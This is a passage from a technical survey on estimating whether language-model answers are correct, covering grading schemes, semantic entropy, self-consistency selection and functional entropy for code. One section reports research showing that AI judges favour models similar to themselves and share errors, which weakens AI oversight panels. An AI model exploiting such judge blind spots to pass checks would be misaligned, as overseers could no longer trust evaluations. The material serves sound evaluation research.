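| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with true additions | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals |
| Partial | Only part of what the question requires | Paris and Rome |
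| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Wrong | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | Europe has no cities |

The eight classes run from best to worst, with the first three tied. Two annotators sorted about 1,000 short answers from each of three models, and all eight classes occurred. GPT-4o's answers were alternative-correct 24% of the time, so a strict comparison with the single reference would have marked those answers wrong.

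The pass mark can greatly affect how many real answers count as right. If the top four classes count, GPT-4o scores 83%, Qwen3-8B 81% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 53%. If partial answers count too, Gemini rises to 78%, and Qwen, at 88%, overtakes GPT-4o, at 86%. An estimator calibrated under one rule would be badly miscalibrated for Gemini under the other.

A binary label is good enough when few answers fall between correct and incorrect, or when users would treat those in-between answers alike. It is too coarse when different faults call for different actions. A user can ask a follow-up question about a partial answer if the gap is obvious, but may never notice a false addition. Which fault is worse also depends on how the answer is used. Yotkova and colleagues rank partial answers above those with a false addition, but a list of side effects that omits the dangerous one could do more harm than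 a complete list with one invented entry.

The scheme gives each answer only one label, although an answer can be incomplete and also contain a false claim. Only one person labelled each answer, so nobody knows how often two people would choose the same label.

A simpler scheme that labels answers correct, incomplete or incorrect may be enough. Mankour and colleagues used this scheme, and their best judge agreed with people on over 80% of answers. Labels of that quality can be used to tell apart a system that is right 40% of the time from one that is right 60%, but not the top two systems, which scored 62% and 60%.

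An estimator of P(correct) still needs a yes-or-no event to predict. Labellers can record the finer class and convert it to 1 or 0 afterwards, so that a user with a different definition of "correct" can change which classes count as 1 without relabelling the answers.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge model that has learned something false will accept other models' answers when they repeat the error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions with and without answer options. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, defined as agreement beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The judges then graded the free-form answers without reference answers.

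All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some correlation is expected, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple choice (51% against 41%). The control for accuracy also used multiple-choice results, which can be a poor guide to free-form answers, so the remaining correlations may partly reflect real differences in quality. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that matchers favoured their own answers, perhaps because a judge that has a reference answer relies less on what it would have answered itself.

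The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different companies, but it helps less than the number of judges suggests. *Checking the Checkers* puts nine leading judges at about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, whose main test did not involve grading answers. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took their majority view as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of φ̄, the effective number of votes is

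$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Averaging the nine votes reduces random error about as much as averaging two independent votes. With the same correlation between judges, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

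Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, which may have raised the correlation, but on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 in a separate test, where they chose the better of two responses to a prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a different panel of ten open-weight judges at 3.51 votes, and found that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ when judges evaluate open-ended text, and the judges had no reference answers. A panel is therefore not always worth two votes, but its unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

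Shared errors also limit a method that Badshah and Sajjad propose to reduce the number of judgements. Two judges compare an answer with the reference, and a third votes only if they disagree, so the third can't correct a mistake that the first two share. Agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's κ, another chance-corrected measure, was between 0.91 and 0.99 on three sets of short factual questions. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, where many questions have several acceptable answers.

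### A labelling procedure

Researchers should write down what counts as correct before labeling any answers. The definition has to cover incomplete answers, added false claims, hedged or multiple answers, and rounding. It also needs a date, because facts change. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, graders marked a correct answer wrong because the reference answer still listed Cleveland as Ohio's largest city. Written rules also help AI judges. *SoK* reports that on German law exams, GPT-5's agreement with human graders improved more when it was given the grading scheme than when it was given the model solution, and improved most when it was given both.

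Two people should then independently label the same random sample without seeing the estimator's score, any judge's verdict or the model's name. The sample should include answers that all the judges agreed on, since checking only disagreements would miss errors the judges share.

The researcher should calculate agreement before the two labellers discuss their disagreements, and report both raw and chance-corrected figures. For a judge, the researcher should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because an estimator can learn to exploit either. Agreement measured on a small sample is less precise. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of 200 answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, compared with about 12 points for 83% agreement on 35 answers.

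In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), a panel of three judges with reference answers agreed with the human majority 95.3% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 91.9% of the time. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so agreeing with it is easier than agreeing with one other person, and the higher figure doesn't show that the panel is better than a person. A fair comparison would measure how often each person agrees with the majority of the others.

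When the two labellers disagree, they can discuss the case or pass it to a third person with more expertise. Some disagreements come from a labeller's mistake and others from a gap in the definition of a correct answer. If there is a gap, the researcher should amend the definition and check the earlier labels against it.

Some cases will remain undecided and should stay in the data under their own label. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) had four annotators label 48 responses to check a judge. A length limit had cut off ten responses, and on these the annotators agreed little better than chance (κ = 0.14). The annotators split evenly on another three. The study left all 13 out of its main comparison but reported their number and the reasons for excluding them.

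Leaving out undecidable answers without saying so can make an estimator look better than it is, because the remaining answers are the easy ones to judge. Suppose 130 of 200 answers are right, 50 are wrong and 20 are undecidable. Dropping the 20 gives a base rate of 72% correct, but the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 75%. The researcher can report the estimator's results twice, first counting the undecidable answers as wrong and then as right.

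## Comparing several prose answers to the same question

Researchers can use labelled answers to test replacements for exact matching. The simplest replacement keeps the vote that Wang and colleagues introduced but counts answers together when they have the same meaning, instead of only when their strings are identical.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, carried it out in four steps:

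1. Put the question to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Take two answers and test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. The test includes the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Group two answers together if the entailment holds in both directions. To save work, compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and start a new group if none matches.
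4. Compute the entropy of the group sizes.

If group *j* holds a share *p*ⱼ of the samples, the entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

In the earlier example, ten differently worded sentences gave 42 six times, 40 twice, and 44 and 24 once each. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.09 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten sentences meant the same thing, and ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each sentence counted as a different answer.

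This formula is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The original version weights each group by the token probabilities of its members, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Semantic entropy is a single score for the whole question, so the sentence that gives 24 has the same score, 1.09, as the sentences that give 42. To score a particular answer, one can use its group's share instead, which is 0.6 for 42 and 0.1 for 24. Both the entropy and the group's share need calibrating, as the ordinary vote share does.

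Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life science, real search queries and arithmetic word problems, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in one sentence and did not see the source passages, because the passages would have made the questions too easy. For each question, they also generated one answer at low randomness to serve as the model's best attempt. They then checked how well the entropy predicted whether that answer was wrong.

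| Estimator | Mean AUROC over 30 pairings of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The 0.10 gap between the first and third rows shows how much grouping by meaning helps. The classifier did worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. These models are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

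### Ten samples miss some of the meanings

If a model is equally likely to give any of twenty answers with different meanings, the true entropy is ln 20 = 3.00, but an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30. The estimate is too low whenever the samples miss meanings that the model would sometimes produce.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turn up only once, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. With *n* samples, of which *f*₁ are the only member of their group, the estimated coverage is

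$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

and the corrected entropy is

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{j} \frac{\hat{C}p_j \ln(\hat{C}p_j)}{1-(1-\hat{C}p_j)^n}$$

Multiplying by the coverage shrinks each share to leave some probability for meanings that were not sampled. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that share appears at least once in *n* samples, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. In the example, 44 and 24 each appear once in ten samples, so the coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and the entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42.

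When all ten answers have different meanings, the coverage is zero and the formula cannot be used. McCabe and colleagues therefore added a second estimate of the number of meanings, calculated from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the second when every answer has a different meaning.

They tested the correction on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They measured error against the entropy calculated from 100 samples, which is itself only an estimate. With ten samples, their version had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-2-9B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.64 for the plain formula, 0.96 for the ecologists' correction and 0.78 for theirs. The estimated number of meanings was better at picking out wrong answers than any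 version of the entropy, so a builder who only needs a ranking could start with that.

The correction assumes that the answers are grouped correctly. If a strict equivalence test puts a paraphrase in its own group, the entropy is already too high, and the correction raises it further because of the extra singleton.

*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) handles missing meanings differently, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers and treating the remainder as unknown. Five sampled answers with a total probability of 0.8 leave less unknown than five with a total of 0.4, although ordinary semantic entropy can be the same for both. On TriviaQA, this method raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.832 for Llama-2-7b and from 0.786 to 0.804 for an instruction-tuned Falcon-40b. It needs token probabilities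 and works only for short answers, because any long answer has a tiny probability and nearly everything would count as unknown.

### Picking the most typical answer

Sorting ten answers by entailment takes up to 90 checks, because each of the 45 pairs may need checking in both directions. Four other methods avoid these checks. They are mainly meant to pick the answer that best represents the samples, so most of the evidence for them is about the accuracy of the chosen answer rather than the quality of a confidence score.

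**Universal self-consistency** puts all the samples into one prompt and asks a language model which is most consistent with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, using eight samples on mathematics, code, summaries and open questions from TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, where ordinary voting is impossible, a grading model rated 67.7% of PaLM 2-L's selected answers as truthful, compared with 62.9% for a random sample and 62.1% for answers generated without randomness. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the gain over a random sample was smaller, from 80.6% to 82.5%.

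The selecting model can also use partial agreement. In one of the paper's examples, each sample is a list of names and no two lists are identical, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others. Shuffling the samples hardly changed the results. Adding samples did not always help, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when the number rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with counting and with reading long prompts.

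**ModeX** (Choi and Li, 2026) selects an answer by measuring shared wording instead of using a model to choose. It compares every two answers by their single words, word pairs and word triples, and links them more strongly the more they share. It then splits this network in two where the links are weakest, keeps the part with more answers, and repeats until no clear split remains. Finally, it selects the answer with the strongest links to the rest of the remaining group.

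Choi and Li tested this method on news summaries, code and mathematics. They compared it with giving a single answer, having a judge choose among the samples, and using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. In mathematics, the method raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 38.8% for a single answer to 49.3% with 16 samples. Using the judge gave 38.7%, and using the reward model gave 63.0%. Choosing the sample with the most probable tokens gave 48.0%, so most of the gain did not require comparing answers.

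Shared wording is a poor guide to meaning. The measure adds three overlap scores of up to 1 each. "Take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol" have opposite meanings but score 0.67 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.77 out of 3, while "The total is 42" and "That makes forty-two in all" mean the same thing but score 0. Choi and Li acknowledge that their method can miss valid paraphrases.

**Embedding-based agreement** compares meaning more directly. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that marks a point in space, with answers of similar content close together. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) group these points automatically and choose the answer nearest the centre of the largest group. They tested the method on the same three kinds of task as ModeX, against baselines that included universal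 self-consistency and self-certainty, a score based on token probabilities.

On 500 MATH problems, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 52.8% with one sample to 57.6% with 4, 61.9% with 16 and 63.8% with 64, then levelled off. Universal self-consistency did about as well with 4 or 8 samples but worse with 16. On summaries, the gain was only about one point of ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary. Grouping the answers added little, since choosing the answer nearest the centre of all the points did almost as well. Choosing the answer farthest from the centre lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

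**Latent self-consistency** compares answers using the answering model's own internal states. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, append six special tokens to each finished answer and record the model's internal state at those tokens. They train only these tokens, so that answers with the same conclusion get similar states. The method picks the answer most similar to the others, giving close matches more weight. It adds almost no time because it reuses the computation from writing the answers, but it requires access to the model's internals.

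Oh and Lee compared it with ordinary voting, universal self-consistency and a word-overlap method on six short-answer and five long-answer tests, with ten samples per question. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 72.3% on the short-answer tests, about the same as voting (72.2%) and higher than universal self-consistency (67.7%). On the long-answer tests, it averaged 65.2% and universal self-consistency averaged 64.8%. With Qwen3-8B, the word-overlap method did slightly better than both.

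All four papers include MATH problems, which gives a rough common reference. The papers use different models and problem sets, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Method and model | Samples | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Cost beyond sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency, PaLM 2-L | 8 | 28.0% | 37.4% | A long extra prompt, which took 7% to 18% more time in Oh and Lee's tests |
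| ModeX, Qwen 7B | 16 | 71.0% | 78.0% | Word counts and a small matrix calculation |
| Embedding-based agreement, Llama 3.1-8B | 16 | 52.8% | 61.9% | One pass of an embedding model per answer |
| Latent self-consistency, Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 39.4% | 52.6% | Under 1% more time, after training the six tokens |

Ordinary voting on extracted answers reached 37.9% in the first row's test and 52.5% in the last row's. The new methods thus roughly match voting on tests where it can be used, and they also work on free-form responses that have no short final answer to extract.

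Detecting the majority answer more reliably does not necessarily produce better answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Oh and Lee's method picked an answer from the true majority group 93% of the time, compared with 81% for universal self-consistency. But the majority was often wrong, so the method's choices were truthful no more often (43.5%, compared with 44.2% for universal self-consistency).

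A builder can turn any of these methods into an estimator by scoring an answer on its average similarity to the other samples. Oh and Lee do this and report low calibration error.

### Where equivalence breaks down

Whether two answers are equivalent depends on how much detail the question requires. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put them in separate groups and the entropy wrongly signalled an error. Most people asking that question would consider the answers equivalent, though a lawyer checking a deadline might not.

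Loosening the test causes a different problem. Suppose it accepts a year and a date within that year as equivalent. Then "1 October 1998" matches "1998", and "1998" matches "3 March 1998", but the two dates contradict each other. Equivalence should be transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but here it is not. Because the method compares each new answer only with a group's first member, the grouping depends on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, all three answers form one group, but if "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts a second group.

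Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues counted such inconsistencies on TriviaQA, with five short answers per question. On average, each question had about 0.01 pairs of answers that shared a group without entailing each other, and fewer than 0.03 pairs that entailed each other but were in different groups. The problem is therefore rare for short answers. However, the count measures only how often the groups contradict the entailment model's outputs, not how often those outputs are wrong.

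Longer answers to the same question rarely match as a whole. When Farquhar and colleagues resampled sentences from short biographies, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession. The samples differed because the model varied the order of the facts, even if its uncertainty about each one was low. The researchers had to split the biographies into single claims and test each one separately, which suits other long answers too.

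Length adds noise even when a typical answer is easy to find. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that agreement between complete mathematical solutions was consistently a worse guide to correctness than agreement between the final answers extracted from them, because two solutions could reach the same result by different reasoning and so differ greatly.

Some questions have many right answers. If the question asks for any European city and ten samples name ten different ones, the entropy is at its maximum even though every answer is correct. No equivalence test can fix this, because the answers differ in meaning. Grouping answers by meaning suits questions where disagreement implies that at least one answer is wrong.

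### When a model is wrong every time

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. When a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, the entropy is 0, and they exclude such errors from their claims.

How much this exclusion matters depends on the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared small models on questions about financial reports, drawing eight further samples for each question. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, but 19% of its answers were wrong and unanimous. These made up nearly two-thirds of its errors, and no measure of agreement could have caught them. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate, at 60.1%, but much easier to check by resampling, because only 5% of its answers, or about one error in eight, were wrong and unanimous.

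Stronger models have the same problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, rewording each question without changing its meaning. According to a summary in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Of those errors, 77.7% were identical in every version of the question. Rewording a question therefore does not reliably expose a mistake that a model makes consistently.

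*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured how often voting lowers accuracy. Two small models answered all 198 GPQA Diamond science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single sample, voting over all 64 answers lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on some questions tended to be larger than the losses on others.

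Voting can raise or lower accuracy because taking more samples makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's samples give the right answer and 50% give the same wrong one. A vote over 64 samples is then right only about 3% of the time. If the percentages are swapped, voting raises accuracy from 50% to about 97%.

The study also used agreement to decide when to vote. If at least six of eight samples agreed, the program accepted their answer, and otherwise it voted over all 64. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% with always voting, so the rule saved samples but did not improve accuracy. The study used multiple-choice questions and weak models, and Llama scored barely above chance. But option letters need no equivalence test, so bad grouping cannot have caused the failure.

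### Adding disagreement between models

Different models may make different mistakes, so a second model can expose an error that the first repeats every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score. Let *s*_self be the average similarity between a model's own answers to a question, and *s*_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of a panel of models. Then

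$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - s_{\text{self}}, \qquad U_{\text{between}} = s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{self}} + U_{\text{between}} = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model gives the same wrong date every time, *s*_self is 1 and its own uncertainty is 0. If the panel's answers have an average similarity of 0.4 to that date, the total uncertainty is 0.6. The model's self-similarity cancels out of the total, which measures how far its answers are from the panel's.

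Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with ten answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two from each. Using five models raised average AUROC on all ten datasets, by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. On HotpotQA, the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty had an accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 66.2% when uncertainty was measured only by the model's disagreement with itself. In a separate test on short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

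The panel of models brought small gains on TruthfulQA, on grade-school mathematics with written-out reasoning, and on questions about scientific papers. In these tasks, disagreement does not necessarily mean that a model is wrong, because models phrase their reasoning differently and some questions have several valid answers. The panel helped most where correct models agree on one answer and mistaken models give different ones.

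Agreement between models, like agreement within a panel of judges, is weaker evidence than it looks, because different models sometimes make the same mistake. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 of them and chose the same wrong option on six, when about three would be expected by chance. That excess could be luck, but it was statistically significant for the two smaller Claude models. Ding notes that a few of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as independent models would.

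### When to use these methods, and how to tell that grouping has failed

Comparing samples works best when the answer is a phrase or a sentence and only one meaning can be right. It needs no labelled training data, although calibration does need labelled data, and several versions work with commercial services that return only text. It is a poor choice for open-ended advice, long explanations compared as wholes, and subjects where the model has probably learned a common misconception. If the answers are programs, they need to be grouped by what they do when run.

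Ten samples are a reasonable start. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, as did Oh and Lee, and Chen and colleagues recommend about eight for universal self-consistency. With ten or fewer, McCabe and colleagues' correction is worth applying if the entropy itself matters. Embedding-based selection can benefit from up to about 64 samples, if the builder can run that many. If consistent errors are the main worry, spending part of the same budget on other models makes more sense.

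Before trusting the scores, a builder should look at how many groups each question produces. Two patterns suggest a fault:

- **Nearly every question has one giant group.** The entropy is close to 0 throughout and cannot rank the answers. The model may really be consistent, but the equivalence test may also be too lax, or the sampling may have too little randomness. To find out, change a number or insert a "not" in some of the answers and see whether the test separates them from the originals.
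- **Nearly every answer is a singleton.** With ten samples, the entropy is stuck near 2.30. The test may be too strict, the answers may be too long to match as wholes, or the questions may have many right answers. If the test also separates plain paraphrases of one sentence, it is too strict. If it passes that check, shorter answers or claim-by-claim scoring may help.

The program can group answers wrongly even when the spread of group sizes looks reasonable. A person should therefore take a few dozen pairs of answers and, without seeing the program's groups, judge whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. The pairs the program wrongly merged should be counted separately from those it wrongly split.

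## Estimating whether code is correct

Programs have an exact definition of sameness of meaning. Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every valid input, even if their text differs. This definition should help semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. However, the language-inference models that group prose answers fail on code, so the method needs a different equivalence test.

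Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, give an example of what an equivalence test has to detect. A passenger's record is a string of 15 characters: ten for the phone number, one for gender, two for age and two for the seat. The task is to count the passengers older than 60. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote three programs that use different loops but all read the two age characters and are right. A weaker open model wrote three programs that look almost identical but read different digits of the phone number, so each is wrong in a different way. A good test would group the three right programs together and put each wrong program in its own group, even though the wrong programs look more alike than the right ones.

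### The method for prose, applied to code

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested whether such methods carry over to code. They used 1,711 problems: 1,055 Python programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 basic Java problems and 270 SQL database queries. For each problem, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three Gemini 2.5 models each wrote one program without random sampling and ten with it. The first was the answer to be scored. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and a query if it returned the same result as a reference query.

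The researchers first grouped the programs with a language-inference model, as is done for prose. On Python and SQL, all eleven programs fell into a single group for more than 80% of the problems. For those problems, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. The AUROC was close to chance, between 0.47 and 0.58, in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and language, and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python.

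Sharma and David had found the same failure with older models. On easy contest problems, the prose version of semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.04 with the share of tests the program passed, where −1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 would mean no relationship.

The language-inference model did pick up some differences between programs. When Bouchard and colleagues skipped the grouping and averaged the model's probability that two programs do not contradict each other, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Converting those probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts lost much of the information.

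### Functional entropy

Bouchard and colleagues fixed this by replacing the language-inference model with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads two programs and decides whether they would give the same outputs on all valid inputs. The answer to be scored starts the first group. The other programs are then grouped as prose answers are, with the judge comparing each one only with the first member of each group. With ten samples, this takes 10 to 55 comparisons.

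If *m* is the number of extra samples and *P*(*C*) is the share of all *m* + 1 programs in group *C*, the functional entropy and the confidence score derived from it are

$$FE = -\sum_{C} P(C)\ln P(C), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{FE}{\ln(m+1)}$$

The confidence is 1 if all the programs are in one group and 0 if each is in a separate group. Bouchard and colleagues also tested two simpler scores from the same judge. The functional equivalence rate is the share of the *m* samples that are equivalent to the answer being scored. Functional sets confidence depends only on the number of groups, |*C*|, and equals (*m* + 1 − |*C*|)/*m*.

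Suppose a model writes eleven programs for the passenger task. Seven are right, including the one to be scored. Three use ">=" instead of ">", so they also count passengers who are exactly 60, and one reads the seat number instead of the age. The entropy of groups of 7, 3 and 1 is 0.86, and ln 11 is 2.40, so the entropy-based confidence is 1 − 0.86/2.40 = 0.64. The equivalence rate is 6/10 = 0.6, and the sets confidence is (11 − 3)/10 = 0.8. If the program to be scored were one of the three with ">=", its equivalence rate would be only 2/10 = 0.2, but the other two scores, like semantic entropy, would be the same.

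The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. CodeBLEU measures how similar two programs are in wording and structure. It does not support SQL.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, grouped by a language-inference model | 0.50–0.53 (one model 0.74) | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
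| Functional sets confidence | 0.83–0.86 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Average CodeBLEU similarity to the samples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | – |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |

One of the three functional scores had the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 pairings. Without recalibration, the calibration error of functional entropy was 0.04 to 0.15 on Python, 0.07 to 0.19 on SQL and 0.16 to 0.22 on Java.

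On Java, the functional scores did little better than CodeBLEU. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that Java's required boilerplate makes the samples too similar. Incorrect labels may be another cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python contest problems but only 53% of the basic Java ones, and all five models scored between 48% and 57% on Java. When strong and weak models fail about equally often on easy problems, some of the problems or tests may be faulty, and no estimator can predict the outcome of a faulty test from the quality of the code.

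Most of the method's cost comes from sampling. For GPT-4o on Python, ten extra samples cost 3.6 cents per problem, and the judge's comparisons cost between 0.2 and 1 cent. In most cases, five samples gave an AUROC within 0.01 to 0.02 of that from ten.

The method also works without token probabilities. Sharma and David obtained similar correlations when they weighted programs by probability (−0.56) and when they counted each program equally (−0.51), and in Bouchard and colleagues' tests a weighted version of functional entropy was never the best score. Weighting can even make the estimate misleading. In the passenger example, Sharma and David's normalised probabilities for the three wrong programs were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The standard entropy of those shares is less than 0.01, which would wrongly suggest near certainty, while equal shares give ln 3 = 1.10. Sharma and David avoid this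 problem by adding up the logarithms without multiplying each by its share.

### How often the judge is wrong

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the programs it had grouped. On 444 Python problems, 96.1% of the groups with more than one member contained only programs that gave the same outputs on all the test inputs. On SQL, the queries either all passed or all failed in 93.1% to 96.7% of such groups, which is a weaker check because two queries can fail in different ways. False equivalences, where the judge groups programs that behave differently, were therefore uncommon.

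False separations were more frequent. When programs gave identical outputs, the researchers found the judge's group that held most of them and counted the rest as wrongly separated. The rate was 10.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs and 17.9% for GPT-4o mini's. Among correct SQL queries, it was 45.1% and 42.4%, respectively. These are upper limits, because programs that agree on the test inputs may differ on others. For instance, two queries may return the same rows from one database but not from another that contains duplicates. The judge is also given only the two programs, not the task, so it may separate programs that differ only on inputs the task rules out.

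A false separation makes a right answer look less certain than it should, while a false equivalence can make a wrong answer look certain. Bouchard and colleagues consider false equivalence more serious, so a judge that mostly makes false separations is safer. The high separation rate on SQL did not ruin the ranking, since the AUROC still reached 0.84. Replacing the judge with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, and replacing it with GPT-4o mini lowered the AUROC by up to 0.07.

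### Why no method can always decide equivalence

No checker can always determine whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose one could. Take any program *R*. Write a program *A* that runs *R*, ignores the result and then outputs 0, and a program *B* that outputs 0 immediately. *A* and *B* are equivalent exactly when *R* eventually stops, because *A* never outputs anything if *R* runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether a program meets its specification.

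The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual pairs are easy to compare. Two programs are not equivalent if their outputs differ on even one input. Showing that no such input exists is harder, and practical methods approximate it in different ways.

**Running the programs** is the most direct approach. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a set of inputs for each problem, ran every sampled program on all of them, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on every input. Because the programs are only compared with each other, this requires only inputs, which are easier to produce than full tests that also include the expected outputs.

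If two programs give different outputs on the same valid input, and neither depends on chance or the time of day, they are not equivalent. The method's typical mistake is to merge programs that differ only on an input nobody tried. In the passenger example, if the method tested only a list with ages 25, 61 and 80, it would merge the programs that use ">" with those that use ">=". Adding a passenger aged exactly 60 would separate them.

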